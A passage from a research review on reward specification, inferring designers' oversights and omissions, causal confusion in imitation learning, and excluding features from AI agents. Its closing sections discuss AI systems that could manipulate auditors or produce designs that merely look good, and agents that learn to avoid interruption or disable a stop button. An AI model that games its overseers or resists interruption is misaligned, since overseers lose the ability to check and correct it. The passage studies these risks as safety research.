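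Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, found that even when they gave a language model an extremely detailed description of the true reward, the reward function it wrote was often no better aligned than one written without any description.

Their own system, EARS, uses language models to choose the features and sets the weights from preferences. One language model plays a stakeholder and another a facilitator. They discuss what people might want from the task, work out which of these objectives the agent can measure from its observations, and write code for a small set of features. The system then invents trajectories by picking a random total for each feature from a plausible range, and collects preferences between pairs of them. The trajectories in each pair differ in at most two features, which should make them easier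 to compare. The agent never has to act in the environment during this process.

In tests on pandemic policy, insulin dosing and highway driving, EARS produced rewards closer to the true one than direct prompting did. This held whether the preferences were simulated from the true reward or came from a language model that had only a written description of the objectives. EARS also did at least as well as methods that compared real trajectories.

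Invented trajectories avoid one limit of the earlier methods because the system could compare ten steps with three rug cells to fourteen steps with none, even if no training room contained a rug. This works only if rugs came up in the two language models' discussion and the robot's observations include them. The discussion would also leave a record of which objectives the models considered and which ones the agent couldn't measure. A robot with access to that record could check whether a rug term had been available, which inverse reward design has to assume, but it would be learning what the language models considered rather than what the person they stood in for had in mind.

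## Inferring what the designer overlooked and what their silence means

A robot using inverse reward design can explain a missing rug term only as the designer's indifference or random error. To recognise that the designer never thought of the rug, it also needs a model of what people notice and ignore. Cognitive scientists have developed such models to explain how people plan. They have also studied what listeners and learners conclude when a speaker or teacher leaves something out, which is relevant when a designer knew about the rug but didn't mention it.

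### How people simplify a problem

People often plan with a simplified version of a problem, which Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, call a construal. Their theory, value-guided construal, divides a problem into cause-effect relationships, such as walking towards a couch and bumping into it. A construal c is a subset of these relationships, and its value is

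VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|.

Here π_c is the best plan for the simplified problem, U(π_c) is how well that plan works in the real problem, and |c| is the number of relationships the person has to keep in mind. A detail belongs in the construal only if it improves the outcome by enough to outweigh the effort of representing it.

Suppose the designer has to choose in person between the ten-move route across the rug and the fourteen-move route around it, and that keeping the dirt in mind takes mental effort as bad as one extra move. If each of the three dirty pushes is as bad as five extra moves, a designer who ignores the dirt crosses the rug, for a total of 25. One who keeps it in mind goes around, for a total of 15, so the dirt is worth thinking about. If each dirty push is only as bad as 1.5 extra moves, the total is 14.5 for ignoring the dirt and still 15 for keeping it in mind. The designer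 then does better to ignore it, even though the route around the rug, at 14 moves, is slightly better before counting the mental effort.

In this theory, people simplify their picture of what actions lead to but keep the same values, so a designer who leaves the dirt out of a plan still minds the dirt.

To test the theory, Ho and colleagues had 161 people steer a dot through twelve on-screen mazes. Each maze had seven obstacles, all in plain view. After each maze, participants rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. The researchers calculated the value of all 128 possible construals of each maze and found that participants reported more awareness of the obstacles that, according to the theory, they should represent.

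A stricter test used mazes in which some obstacles lay far from the best route but mattered a lot for choosing it. The 78 participants had to remember which of two positions had held an obstacle, and the theory predicted both their accuracy and their confidence. Looking at the maze or moving through it might have produced the same memories without any planning, so the researchers tested two more groups. One group of 88 people looked at the same patterns for the same time while doing an unrelated task, and another group of 80 followed a trail of breadcrumbs along an earlier participant's path. The theory still improved predictions of what the planners remembered after accounting for these two groups' memories. It also predicted which obstacles people would reveal when they had to uncover them one at a time with the mouse.

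Ho and colleagues leave open how people find a good construal. Computing U(π_c) exactly means testing a plan against the full problem, so searching for the best simplification takes more work than planning with every detail. In *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) propose a process that takes less work. A person starts with almost nothing in mind and imagines moving towards the goal. When the next imagined step would hit an obstacle, the person adds that obstacle to their mental model and plans again from there. Obstacles that haven't come up for a while fade from memory.

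Chen and colleagues reanalysed the maze data. On one of the memory tests, the new just-in-time model did about as well as value-guided construal, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.93 respectively. The just-in-time model was clearly better at predicting which obstacles people uncovered with the mouse (0.88 against 0.65 on one set of mazes, and 0.95 against 0.74 on the other).

They then designed an experiment in which the just-in-time model and value-guided construal make opposite predictions. Participants saw a ball above an array of obstacles and predicted which of five buckets it would land in. The ball was sure to hit some obstacles that made no difference to which bucket it landed in. Other obstacles made a large difference, but the ball hit them in only about half of the simulated falls. People remembered the inconsequential obstacles better, as the just-in-time model predicts. Its predictions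 correlated with people's memory at 0.84, while those of value-guided construal correlated at −0.65.

The two accounts lead to different conclusions when a rug is left out of the model. If designers include whatever would change the result, the omission is some evidence that the rug hardly matters. But if they include only what they notice while imagining the task, a designer who pictures the robot going around through the hallway may never think of the rug, even if they would mind the dirt a lot. Chen and colleagues tested their model only on simple scenes that stayed in view, and they expect that in familiar settings people also use what they already know about which details matter.

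### Inferring preferences and oversights together

An observer who knows how people simplify can work backwards from what someone does to what they probably overlooked. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, infer a person's reward R and construal T̃ jointly from observed behaviour ζ:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃).

T̃ is the person's simplified idea of what each action leads to. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning sets T̃ equal to the true transition model T, which assumes the person overlooked nothing. An observer who assumes this may see a pedestrian standing in a bike lane and conclude that the pedestrian wants to be hit by a bicycle.

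Rane and colleagues tested the idea in grid mazes with a pink goal, a yellow goal and three-by-three blue blocks. Some blocks contained a notch, a lighter cell that people can walk through. A person who doesn't notice the notches treats each block as solid and walks around it. The researchers simulated four people, who either noticed the notches or didn't and preferred either pink or yellow, and recorded each in three mazes.

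The difficult case is the person who prefers pink but doesn't notice the notches. In one maze, this person can reach the pink goal without using a notch and does so. In the other two, the only way to pink is through a notch, so the person settles for yellow. A learner that infers only the reward sees two trips to yellow and one to pink, so it concludes with high confidence that the person prefers yellow. The joint learner correctly infers a preference for pink.

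A simplified calculation shows where the confidence comes from. Assume that people who see a way to both goals choose the one they prefer 95% of the time, and that people who see a way to only one goal always go there. If the person noticed every notch, the probability of one trip to pink and two to yellow is 0.045 for someone who prefers yellow and 0.002 for someone who prefers pink. The reward-only learner therefore puts the probability that the person prefers yellow at 95%. If the person missed the notches, the probability of the same three trips is 0.95 for someone who prefers pink and 0.05 for someone who prefers yellow. A learner that starts with all four combinations equally likely (prefers pink or yellow, noticed or missed the notches) puts the probability that the person prefers pink at 91%.

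Rane and colleagues also give a bound, taken from earlier work, on how much the wrong assumption can cost:

|v_joint − v_reward-only| ≤ (γ R_max / (1 − γ)²) · max over s, a of ‖T(· | s, a) − T̃(· | s, a)‖₁.

The left side is the difference in performance, on the real task, between a policy learned with the person's construal and one learned with the true transitions. R_max is the largest absolute reward, and the last factor measures how far the person's expectations are from the truth for the action where they differ most. The possible loss grows with the stakes, the planning horizon and the size of the misunderstanding. For an overlooked notch, the bound is too loose to be useful. The person expects to stay put with probability 1 but would actually move with probability 1, so the last factor is 2. With γ at 0.95, the bound is 760 times R_max, although no two policies can differ by more than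 40 times R_max. The simulations provide the evidence that the error occurs in practice.

The researchers then showed the same recordings to 100 people and asked whether each walker had realised that notches were passable and which goal the walker preferred. In the three easy cases, 98% or 99% of participants identified the preferred goal, and 70% did in the difficult case, which is well above chance. People's answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint learner's and 0.76 with the reward-only learner's, though four cases are very few for a correlation.

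Participants had read beforehand that walkers might not be paying attention to the notches and would always pick their preferred goal if it seemed accessible. The study therefore shows that people can reason about an oversight when someone has told them which one to look for. Rane and colleagues gave the joint learner the same help by specifying that walkers might miss notches. They acknowledge that such a hand-written list would not be enough in real settings.

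The robot can use the same approach to estimate whether the designer overlooked the rug when writing "−1 per step". In the two-route example, a designer who knew about the rug on the shorter route had a 0.12 chance of writing this reward if they minded the dirt and a 0.98 chance if they didn't. A designer who overlooked the rug had a 0.5 chance either way. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that the designer minds the dirt and 0.5 that they overlooked the rug. After reading the reward, it lowers the probability that the designer minds to 0.29, but the probability of an oversight barely changes, to 0.48. If the designer then complains about the dirt, the probability of an oversight rises to 0.81, because a designer who minded and had noticed the rug would probably have written a different reward.

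### Estimating what a person tends to overlook

One omission gives a robot little to go on, but people have habits. A driver from North Dakota learns to look out for ice, and one from southern California may not. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, add such habits to value-guided construal. In their version, a person in state s picks construal C, now a set of objects, with probability

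P(C | s) ∝ exp(VOR(s, C) + Σ λ_i n_i(C)),

where n_i(C) is the number of objects of type i in the construal. A positive λ_i is a bias to attend to that type of object and a negative one is a bias to ignore it. Given a person's actions and a known reward, the method searches for the values of λ that make those actions most probable.

Their first test was a small grid on which a car has to reach a goal worth 100 points. The car loses 10 points for hitting a traffic cone and 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ends the trip. On ice, the car slips sideways with a probability of 0.4. The researchers simulated 1,000 agents with random biases between −50 and 50 for ice, cones and parked cars, and gave the method 125 trips by each agent. It recovered the biases for ice and cones well, but the bias for parked cars was harder to recover.

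Parked cars are so dangerous that the agents attended to them whatever their bias. Suppose a driver who overlooks an object is certain to hit it. Attending to a cone saves 10 points and takes 1 point of mental effort, so a driver with a bias below −9 ignores it. Attending to a parked car saves 100, so drivers with any bias between −50 and 50 attend to it and behave alike. By the same reasoning, a designer's tendency to forget floor coverings would show in projects where the damage was small enough to miss, but not in those where a ruined floor would have been a disaster.

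Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could reproduce an inattentive driver's behavior by attributing unusual preferences to the driver. They generated 100 trips on one road layout by an agent that tended to ignore ice. The learner was given the true reward and could add a bonus for driving on ice, with a separate bonus for ice between two cones. It could also adjust the discount factor and the amount of randomness. Its best imitation was still noisier than the original and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The original agent visited two ice patches about equally often, but the imitation visited one and largely avoided the other. The experiment can't show how common such failures are, because it used a single layout picked to show the problem.

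For a more realistic test, they used ten traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded driving. They simulated 215 agents with different biases about the relative motion of other vehicles and reliably recovered those biases from 80 trips per agent, or about 12 minutes of driving.

All the behaviour the method interpreted was synthetic. In the Waymo scenes, the surrounding vehicles repeated recorded human movements, but a trained policy drove the car of interest, and the researchers let it see only one other vehicle. They used the same theory to generate the trips and to interpret them. The results therefore show that the method can recover biases if people behave as the theory describes. Banerjee and colleagues name tests on human behaviour as an important next step.

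### One behaviour, several explanations

The parked cars are a mild case of a general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, describe a person's behaviour as the result of a reward and a planner, the process that turns the reward into actions. Many different pairs produce the same behaviour. Someone who always takes the shortest path may like short paths and plan well, or may hate short paths and plan as badly as possible. Observing more of the person's behaviour can't rule out the absurd pair, because both pairs predict the same behaviour in every situation.

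Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner minimise it turns the sensible pair into the absurd one, and adds almost nothing to the description's length. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that some absurd pairs are always nearly as simple as possible. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about how people plan, and that behaviour alone can't supply them.

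Value-guided construal provides such assumptions. It holds that people want good outcomes and limit how much detail they consider, so it rules out anyone who plans to fail. Data on memory and mouse movements support the theory, and they matter here because they are evidence about attention that doesn't depend on the choices an observer is trying to explain. But the assumptions can be wrong for a particular person, and an observer who relies on them will then be confidently mistaken about that person's preferences.

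Even with sensible assumptions, an observer can tell the remaining explanations apart only in situations where they predict different actions. In the notched mazes, the decisive evidence comes from the one maze where a person can reach pink without noticing a notch. Without that maze, the probability that the person prefers pink falls from 91% to 35% in the calculation above, and the observer can no longer tell a person who prefers yellow from one who missed the way to pink.

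A robot that finds a rug missing from its model often can't tell why, because the model can be the same whether the designer didn't mind dirt on the rug, forgot the rug or hid it. Another project by the same designer would help if someone had pointed out the rug to the designer there, since forgetting could no longer explain why it was missing.

### Silence as a message

A designer who writes for a reader has another reason to choose what to include. The philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as cooperative, and his maxim of quantity is to give as much information as the purpose requires and no more. In his best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a student applying for a philosophy job and mentions only the student's good English and regular attendance. The reader concludes that the student is not much good at philosophy, because the teacher must know how good the student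 is and was free to write about it.

Probabilistic models of language turn this into a chain of inferences. A literal listener L₀ rules out only the meanings m that would make the sentence u false. A speaker S prefers sentences that would lead such a listener to the right meaning without costing too much effort. A pragmatic listener L₁ then reasons back from the speaker's choice:

S(u | m) ∝ L₀(m | u) exp(−cost(u)),

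L₁(m | u) ∝ S(u | m) P(m).

Inverse reward design has the same structure, with a reward in place of the sentence.

Suppose an owner can tell the robot either "Deliver the box" or "Deliver the box and keep off the rug", and the robot starts out thinking it equally likely that the rug matters and that it doesn't. The short sentence is true in both cases, so a literal listener who hears it still gives a probability of 0.5 that the rug matters. The long sentence would raise that probability to 1. If an owner who cares about the rug chooses each sentence in proportion to these probabilities, they use the short one with a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or one third. An owner who doesn't care always uses the short one. After hearing it, the robot puts the probability that the rug matters at (1/3) / (1/3 + 1), or 0.25.

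The table changes one or two circumstances at a time. The last two rows add a third option, "Deliver the box and never mind the rug", which only an owner who doesn't care would use.

| Circumstances | Probability that the rug matters, before | After "Deliver the box" |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioning the rug costs nothing | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Mentioning the rug has a cost of 2 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| Half of all owners never think of the rug | 0.5 | 0.40 |
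| The owner could also say "never mind the rug" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| As in the row above, and both sides expect robots to spare rugs | 0.9 | 0.98 |

The effort of speaking up and the chance of an oversight both weaken the inference. In the fourth row it disappears, because an owner who doesn't care has as much reason to speak up as one who does. In the last row, silence is evidence that the rug matters, because the owner expects a robot to spare it without being told and would need to mention it only if they wanted something unusual. The meaning of silence therefore depends on what both sides take for granted without instruction, which becomes important for instructions to language models.

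McDowell and Goodman (2019), in *Learning from Omission*, used this kind of reasoning to teach a program what words mean. Their data came from reference games, in which a speaker describes one of several items so that a listener can pick it out. A learner that only matches words to items ignores the words the speaker could have chosen but didn't. They built the speaker-listener reasoning into training, and the resulting models interpreted descriptions more accurately, especially when data was sparse and the language complex.

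People don't always reason this way. In one-shot reference games, listeners have favoured the pragmatic interpretation after a colour word such as "blue" but not after a shape word such as "boot". An agent that draws strong conclusions from an owner's silence may therefore assume the owner chose their words more carefully than people usually do.

### What children infer from a teacher's omissions

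Teaching gives clearer evidence, because experimenters can control what the teacher knows and why the lesson ends. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues start from a model in which a helpful teacher picks the demonstration that most raises the learner's belief in the truth. A teacher who knows that a toy has two functions should show both, since showing only one would leave the learner uncertain. A learner who expects this and is shown only one function will conclude that the toy has no others. If the demonstrator found the function by accident, the learner can't conclude anything about the rest of the toy.

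In the first experiment, 85 preschoolers played with a toy that had four hidden functions: a squeaking tube, a light, a musical pad and a mirror. Before they played, an adult told some of the children that she would show them how the toy worked, then made it squeak. Others saw the same lesson, but the adult immediately interrupted it to attend to something else. With a third group, the adult said she had just found the toy and made it squeak as if by accident. The rest saw no demonstration.

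| What the child saw | Playing time (seconds) | Different kinds of action | Share of time on the squeaker | Other functions found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A complete lesson | 119 | 4.0 | 68% | 0.72 |
| An interrupted lesson | 180 | 5.3 | 53% | 1.30 |
| An accidental discovery | 133 | 5.9 | 38% | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 206 | 6.2 | – | 1.15 |

Children who saw the complete lesson explored least and found the fewest other functions. They reasoned sensibly but reached a false conclusion because the experimenter had deliberately withheld the other functions.

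A second experiment, with 64 preschoolers, tested whether it matters who is being taught. Children taught directly found an average of 0.50 of the toy's three other functions, and those who overheard another child being taught found 0.75. Children who overheard the adult teaching their parent found 1.31, and those who watched her squeak the toy for her own enjoyment found 1.00. Bonawitz and colleagues' explanation is that a teacher might leave out what an adult already knows, whereas a lesson for another child suits someone who knows as little as the observer does. The children may also have paid less attention when the pupil was their parent, although they learned how the squeaker worked equally well.

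Shneidman, Gweon and colleagues, in *Learning From Others and Spontaneous Exploration*, found a similar effect in 77 two-year-olds in the United States, who explored less after a lesson than after an interrupted lesson, an accidental one or none at all. However, an online version of the toy task did not produce this effect. *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* compares demonstrations with guided exploration and finds that teaching and exploring can go together.

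Older children also hold omissions against the teacher. Six- and seven-year-olds rate a teacher lower for showing only one function of a toy that has several than for giving the same demonstration with a toy that has just one. After a teacher leaves something out, six-year-olds explore the next toy more broadly. A robot could do the same with a designer. If it discovers that the designer forgot about rugs, it should raise its estimate of how often this designer forgets things and draw weaker conclusions from the designer's other omissions.

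Gweon, Shafto and Schulz, in *Development of Children's Sensitivity to Overinformativeness in Learning and Teaching*, point out that information a teacher needs to give a beginner can be superfluous for a pupil who already knows the subject. A designer may likewise leave rugs out because they believe the robot already knows about them.

### When a designer's silence is informative

A robot could learn something from a designer's silence about a feature only under three conditions, which the toy experiments vary. The designer must have known about the feature, unlike the adult who had just found the toy. The designer must have been able to mention it easily, unlike the adult who had to break off the lesson. The designer must also have expected the robot to notice the omission and draw the inference. The children who overheard a lesson for their parent had reason to doubt this, because the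 teacher had chosen what to show with someone else in mind.

A robot can often check the first two conditions. Test logs may show that the designer saw rugs during development. If the configuration file has a blank field for floor coverings, mentioning rugs would probably have taken a few seconds, but if the model format has no such field, it would probably have taken weeks of work. A missing penalty for rugs is more informative if the designer added penalties for scratched walls and broken vases than if the reward counts only time.

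The third condition applies to instructions more than to rewards. Someone who writes a reward for an ordinary planner doesn't expect it to infer anything from a missing term, so a robot that looks for hints in the reward will find some the designer didn't intend. The missing term can still be evidence of the kind that inverse reward design uses, but that evidence comes from the behaviour the designer foresaw rather than from a message.

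When all three conditions hold, the robot can conclude that the designer saw no need for it to do anything special about the feature, but it still can't tell whether the omission was a simplification or an exclusion.

None of these studies had designers as participants, so applying the findings to designers is an extrapolation. Participants in the maze studies could see every obstacle on the screen and chose which ones to think about. The designer of a household robot may never have had a chance to see the rug, and a theory of attention can't explain that kind of omission. Each added feature also takes computing time and engineering work, so counting the details a person has in mind probably misjudges the resources a model needs. Finally, a team often builds the model. An engineer who tested the robot may have known about rugs while the colleague who wrote the reward did not, and a single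 construal can't represent both.

The teachers in the toy experiments watched their pupils' faces and prepared a lesson of a few seconds about one object. A designer may finish a model months before the robot encounters a rug, and may never learn how the robot interpreted the model. Researchers could test how well the theories carry over to designers by adapting the mouse experiment. Designers would uncover a room's contents one item at a time, then write a model of the room. Researchers would record which omitted features each designer had looked at and score a robot's guesses about oversights against that record.

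## Features left out so that the agent will not use them

An excluded feature can look more useful in training than it is in deployment. The hidden rug, for example, lay beside the destination in every training room. Suppose the robot discovers the rug and can find its way either by rugs or by a sign on the wall, which it reads correctly 95% of the time. If only three homes in ten have a rug beside the destination, following rugs lowers its success rate from 95% to 30%, even though rugs were the more reliable guide in training.

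In this case the designer excluded the rug to make the robot more reliable. Designers also exclude features to protect people, because they expect the agent to use that information in harmful ways.

### Extra inputs in imitation learning

In imitation learning, a policy learns to reproduce an expert's actions from recorded demonstrations. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two driving models that differ only in their camera image. One image shows the road and the dashboard, and the other has the dashboard masked. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Both models fit the recordings well, but only the one with the masked dashboard drives well, because the other has learned to brake when the light is on.

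A small calculation shows why the recordings don't reveal the mistake. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, the expert brakes ten times for 20 frames each, and the light lags one frame behind the pedal. A policy that brakes whenever the light is on differs from the expert only in the first frame of each braking and the first frame after it, so it matches 98% of the recording. On the road it never brakes, because the light comes on only after someone has braked.

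De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification. They reproduced it in five standard tasks by adding the previous action to the policy's input. In three Atari games, they drew it on the screen as a small digit. Every policy predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. But the policies given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never did. In Pong, the policy that saw the digit predicted better but played worse than the one that didn't.

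They also cite an earlier driving experiment in a realistic video game, which compared two policies that were identical except that only one received the car's past positions. The policy with the history had the lower prediction error (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989), but the other drove nearly twice as far and averaged about half as many collisions (3.38 against 6.49).

To fix this, they let the learner find out by trial which inputs to ignore. A single network trains with random subsets of its inputs set to zero. It then runs a few episodes with different subsets, estimates how each input affects the score, and keeps the best combination. In two simple control tasks, tens of episodes were enough to identify the right inputs. In two of the three Atari games, the method matched a policy trained without the digit. An agent could test a restored feature the same way, but only if it can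 practise safely and have its results scored.

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) addresses the same problem in a model that drove a real car. The model received up to eight seconds of the car's past motion. In the recordings, an expert driver slows down before a stop sign, so a model can learn to stop only when it is already slowing down. When it drives by itself, nothing makes it start slowing down, so it never stops. The researchers therefore deleted the past motion from half of the training examples, which forced the model to use other cues.

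They later removed stop signs from 20 simulated scenes and found that the model stopped only when there was a sign. However, every model they tested was trained with this deletion, so the experiments don't show how much it contributed. De Haan and colleagues tried a similar method on their own tasks, and it helped on some, but less than searching for the right inputs. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) named this form of the mistake the copycat problem because the learner repeats its own last action.

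### Recent robot learning

The problem persists in newer and much larger models. *CIVIL* (2025) gives an example similar to the one with the rug. If a cup always stands next to a bowl while a person teaches a robot to make coffee, the robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found a similar shortcut in models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. In training, every fast-food order began with two burgers on the table, and the operator packed one before moving on to the fries. When an order began with only one burger, the models skipped it and reached for the fries.

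Designers still respond by removing inputs. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, trained a robot to put a pen into a holder on a table 80 cm high, then changed the table's height. The results table gives the number of successes in 30 attempts.

| What the policy received besides images | 80 cm (as in training) | 72 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
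| The arm's position | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| The arm's position with random errors added to its height | 30 | 24 | 11 |
| The arm's position, corrected by hand for the new table | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Nothing, with an ordinary wrist camera | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Nothing, with two wide-angle wrist cameras | 30 | 30 | 29 |

The policy that received the arm's position had memorised where to move at each position. The third row shows that the information was not harmful in itself, since the policy worked perfectly once someone had adjusted the numbers. Leaving the position out worked only when the policy expressed movements relative to the gripper's current position, so that the same view called for the same movement at any height, and when the cameras showed everything relevant to the task. Removing inputs can also do harm. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Let It Be Simple* that weakening a robot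 policy's inputs lowered its performance in a simulated benchmark.

*Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) set the speed reading of an existing driving model to zero and found that its planning error rose by more than 800%. The model had relied far more on the car's speed than on the road. To avoid this reliance, *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) presents a model that leaves out the car's own status. That model still planned more accurately than models that used the car's status.

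The evidence on memory is more mixed. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, measured how well a robot's last action predicts its next one. Older policies repeated themselves more than the human demonstrators did, but modern diffusion policies, which generate movements by gradually removing noise, made too little use of the past. Training the diffusion policies to predict their past actions as well as their future ones tripled their success rate on average.

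*BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested four real tasks that a robot can't do without memory, such as searching drawers for a key. A policy that saw only the present succeeded in 14.4% of attempts on average. Adding a plain history of past images lowered the average to 12.8% and made performance worse in two of the four tasks. The researchers attribute this to training data that covers too few of the possible histories. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so a robot that makes a mistake soon has a history unlike any in its training data.

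They tested this explanation on a simulated task in which the robot has to enter a password. They trained the policy to keep count of the buttons it had pressed, which is exactly the information the task requires. Its count became more accurate on new expert demonstrations but much less accurate on its own attempts (18%, down from 86%), and its success rate fell from 56% to 19%. Giving the policy only a few key moments from the past, which a vision-language model picked out, raised average success in the real tasks to 53.6%. In one task, a policy given a plain history did as well once it had enough demonstrations.

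More varied data may remove the need for the exclusion. In *MEM*, Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) gave a large robot model a memory, and it did as well as the version without one on tasks that need no memory. They credit this largely to their varied training data. But history can still do harm when something goes wrong. In *MOON* (2026), a navigation agent that was on its route succeeded 27.7 percentage points more often with its full visual history than with none. Once it had strayed, the history made it harder to recover, even when the researchers removed every image taken after the mistake. *Not All History Helps* (2026) finds that a driving planner should keep history only while that history remains reliable.

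This kind of exclusion therefore depends on the training data, much as a simplification depends on the task. A designer who collects demonstrations with rugs in many places may no longer need to hide the rugs from the robot. The robot can't establish this from its existing data, because the forbidden feature improves its predictions there. It needs evidence from rooms where the rug and the destination are apart.

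### Facts the agent should not model

Protective exclusions are still needed when the agent learns better. *Epistemic exclusion* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes a hypothetical AI that does not model some part of reality, or models it only crudely, and does not want to model it better. For example, an AI could avoid modeling human minds in detail so that it can't use such models to manipulate its programmers.

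Yudkowsky asks how anyone could build an AI that predicts everything else in the world very well but doesn't know what is in your basement. This is hard because most facts are connected to many others. An AI that has to predict your electricity bill, the noises under the floor and your trips to the hardware shop will make better predictions if it works out what is down there. It may end up with something that works as a model of the basement without being labelled as one.

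The same difficulty arises in mathematics. A good mathematician who must never know whether 333 is prime would have to avoid ordinary arithmetic whenever it led to 333. The digits add up to 9, so a standard check shows that 333 is divisible by 9, and multiplying 3 by 100 + 10 + 1 also reveals the answer. Yudkowsky points out that nobody had worked out how to build such an exclusion so that the AI would preserve it when modifying itself, but he adds that an exclusion could be good enough in practice without being complete.

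### The debate over models of people

The most developed argument for leaving features out so that an agent will not use them concerns models of people. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argue that researchers should put more effort into advanced AI systems that do not model human preferences, approval or behaviour. They give three main reasons.

One benefit of leaving out information about auditors is that they can check the system more independently. Suppose a system designs a transit network for a new city and the auditors like the result. Their approval is good evidence that the design works if the system has no information about auditors, but a system that has learned what they approve of may have produced a design that merely looks good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this with a student who studies old exams instead of the subject.

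As an illustration, suppose half of the candidate designs are good and the auditors approve 90% of the good ones. If only 5% of the bad designs happen to look convincing, an approved design has a 95% chance of being good. If the system has learned to make half of its bad designs look convincing, that chance falls to 64%. Leaving out human models doesn't fully remove the problem, because people who keep rejecting and rebuilding systems also select for designs that get past them, though Kumar and Garrabrant consider that pressure weaker.

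Bugs are another reason. A programming error that reverses the sign of the objective will make a puzzle-solving system fail at puzzles, but it will make a system meant to satisfy human preferences work against them. The third reason is manipulation, since a system with a good psychological model of people is already close to one that can exploit their mistakes. The two authors also raise the possibility that a detailed simulation of a person could itself suffer.

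They acknowledge that the exclusion would be hard to achieve. It isn't clear how to specify useful tasks without referring to what people want, and even a transit problem reveals something about the people who will ride the trains. In their study of intact vases, Shah and colleagues use this kind of indirect evidence to infer preferences from the state of a room.

Rohin Shah, a co-author of that study, objected that the exclusion would reduce performance too much. An AI could behave in an enormous number of ways, and each bit of information about what people want halves the number that remain. A general rule such as "prefer plans with a low impact" supplies only a few bits. A system that has enough bits to be really useful must understand people well, whether or not it has an explicit model of them. Shah also argued that developers would accept less useful systems only under strong global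 coordination, or if one developer were far ahead of the rest.

In a later conversation with Garrabrant, Shah added that leaving out human models would rule out human oversight of the system's reasoning, since an overseen system is likely to learn about its overseers. Garrabrant replied that manipulation and poor oversight are separate risks, that both deserve work, and that far fewer people were working on systems without human models. Shah still thought such a system was unlikely to succeed, but agreed that directing AI towards physics and engineering would be better than directing it towards sales and marketing.

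AI development has mostly gone against excluding human models. Kumar and Garrabrant expected training on human text and video to be much more likely to produce human models than training in an artificial world, and today's leading systems learn from human text. Their argument applies more readily to specialised systems, whose designers can still choose data that contain little about people.

### Removing the incentive and leaving the knowledge

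A designer may not need to hide a feature if the agent gains nothing by using it. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, study an agent that a person sometimes stops with a button. If interruptions reduce the agent's reward, it may learn to avoid them, for instance by disabling the button. The designer wants the agent to stop when interrupted, but not to plan around interruptions.

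During an interruption, another policy temporarily chooses the agent's actions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates the formal requirement for safe interruptibility. The agent may follow interruptions more and more reliably over time, as long as it remains free often enough to learn, but the policy it learns must still approach the one that would be best without interruptions.

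Some ordinary learning algorithms already meet this requirement. After each action, an agent that learns action values moves its estimate towards a target. Q-learning and a related algorithm called Sarsa use different targets:

Q-learning: r + γ max over a′ of Q(x′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ Q(x′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, x′ is the next state and Q is the estimated value of an action. In Sarsa, a′ is the action the agent takes next. Q-learning uses the best available action, even if the agent takes a different one.

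Suppose a robot can make a delivery through a hall for a reward of 10 or through a back corridor for a reward of 8. In the hall, its owner turns it back half the time, and it then gets no reward. Ignoring discounting, Sarsa learns that entering the hall is worth 5, so the robot takes the corridor, where nobody interrupts it. Q-learning values the hall at 10, as if nobody ever turned the robot back, so the robot keeps using the hall despite the interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

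The robot may know all about the owner and the button, but Q-learning leaves the interruptions out of the value of the hall. This works because an interruption replaces the robot's choice of action. If the owner instead picked up the robot and carried it back, Q-learning would treat this as a result of the robot's own action, and the robot would learn to avoid the hall.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, apply a similar idea to what they call delicate state. This is a part of the world for which it is hard to write a good reward and which an agent could easily harm by trying to influence it. Their main example is the preferences of people who use a recommendation system. They list several reasons for keeping such a feature out of the reward:

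- It may be wrong to rank its values, as with political views.
- The designer may not trust anyone to describe the right ranking.
- The agent might be able to tamper with the mechanism that enforces the reward.
- The law may forbid deliberate influence, as with market prices.
- The agent may have a limited role, like a judge who applies the law without regard to political consequences.

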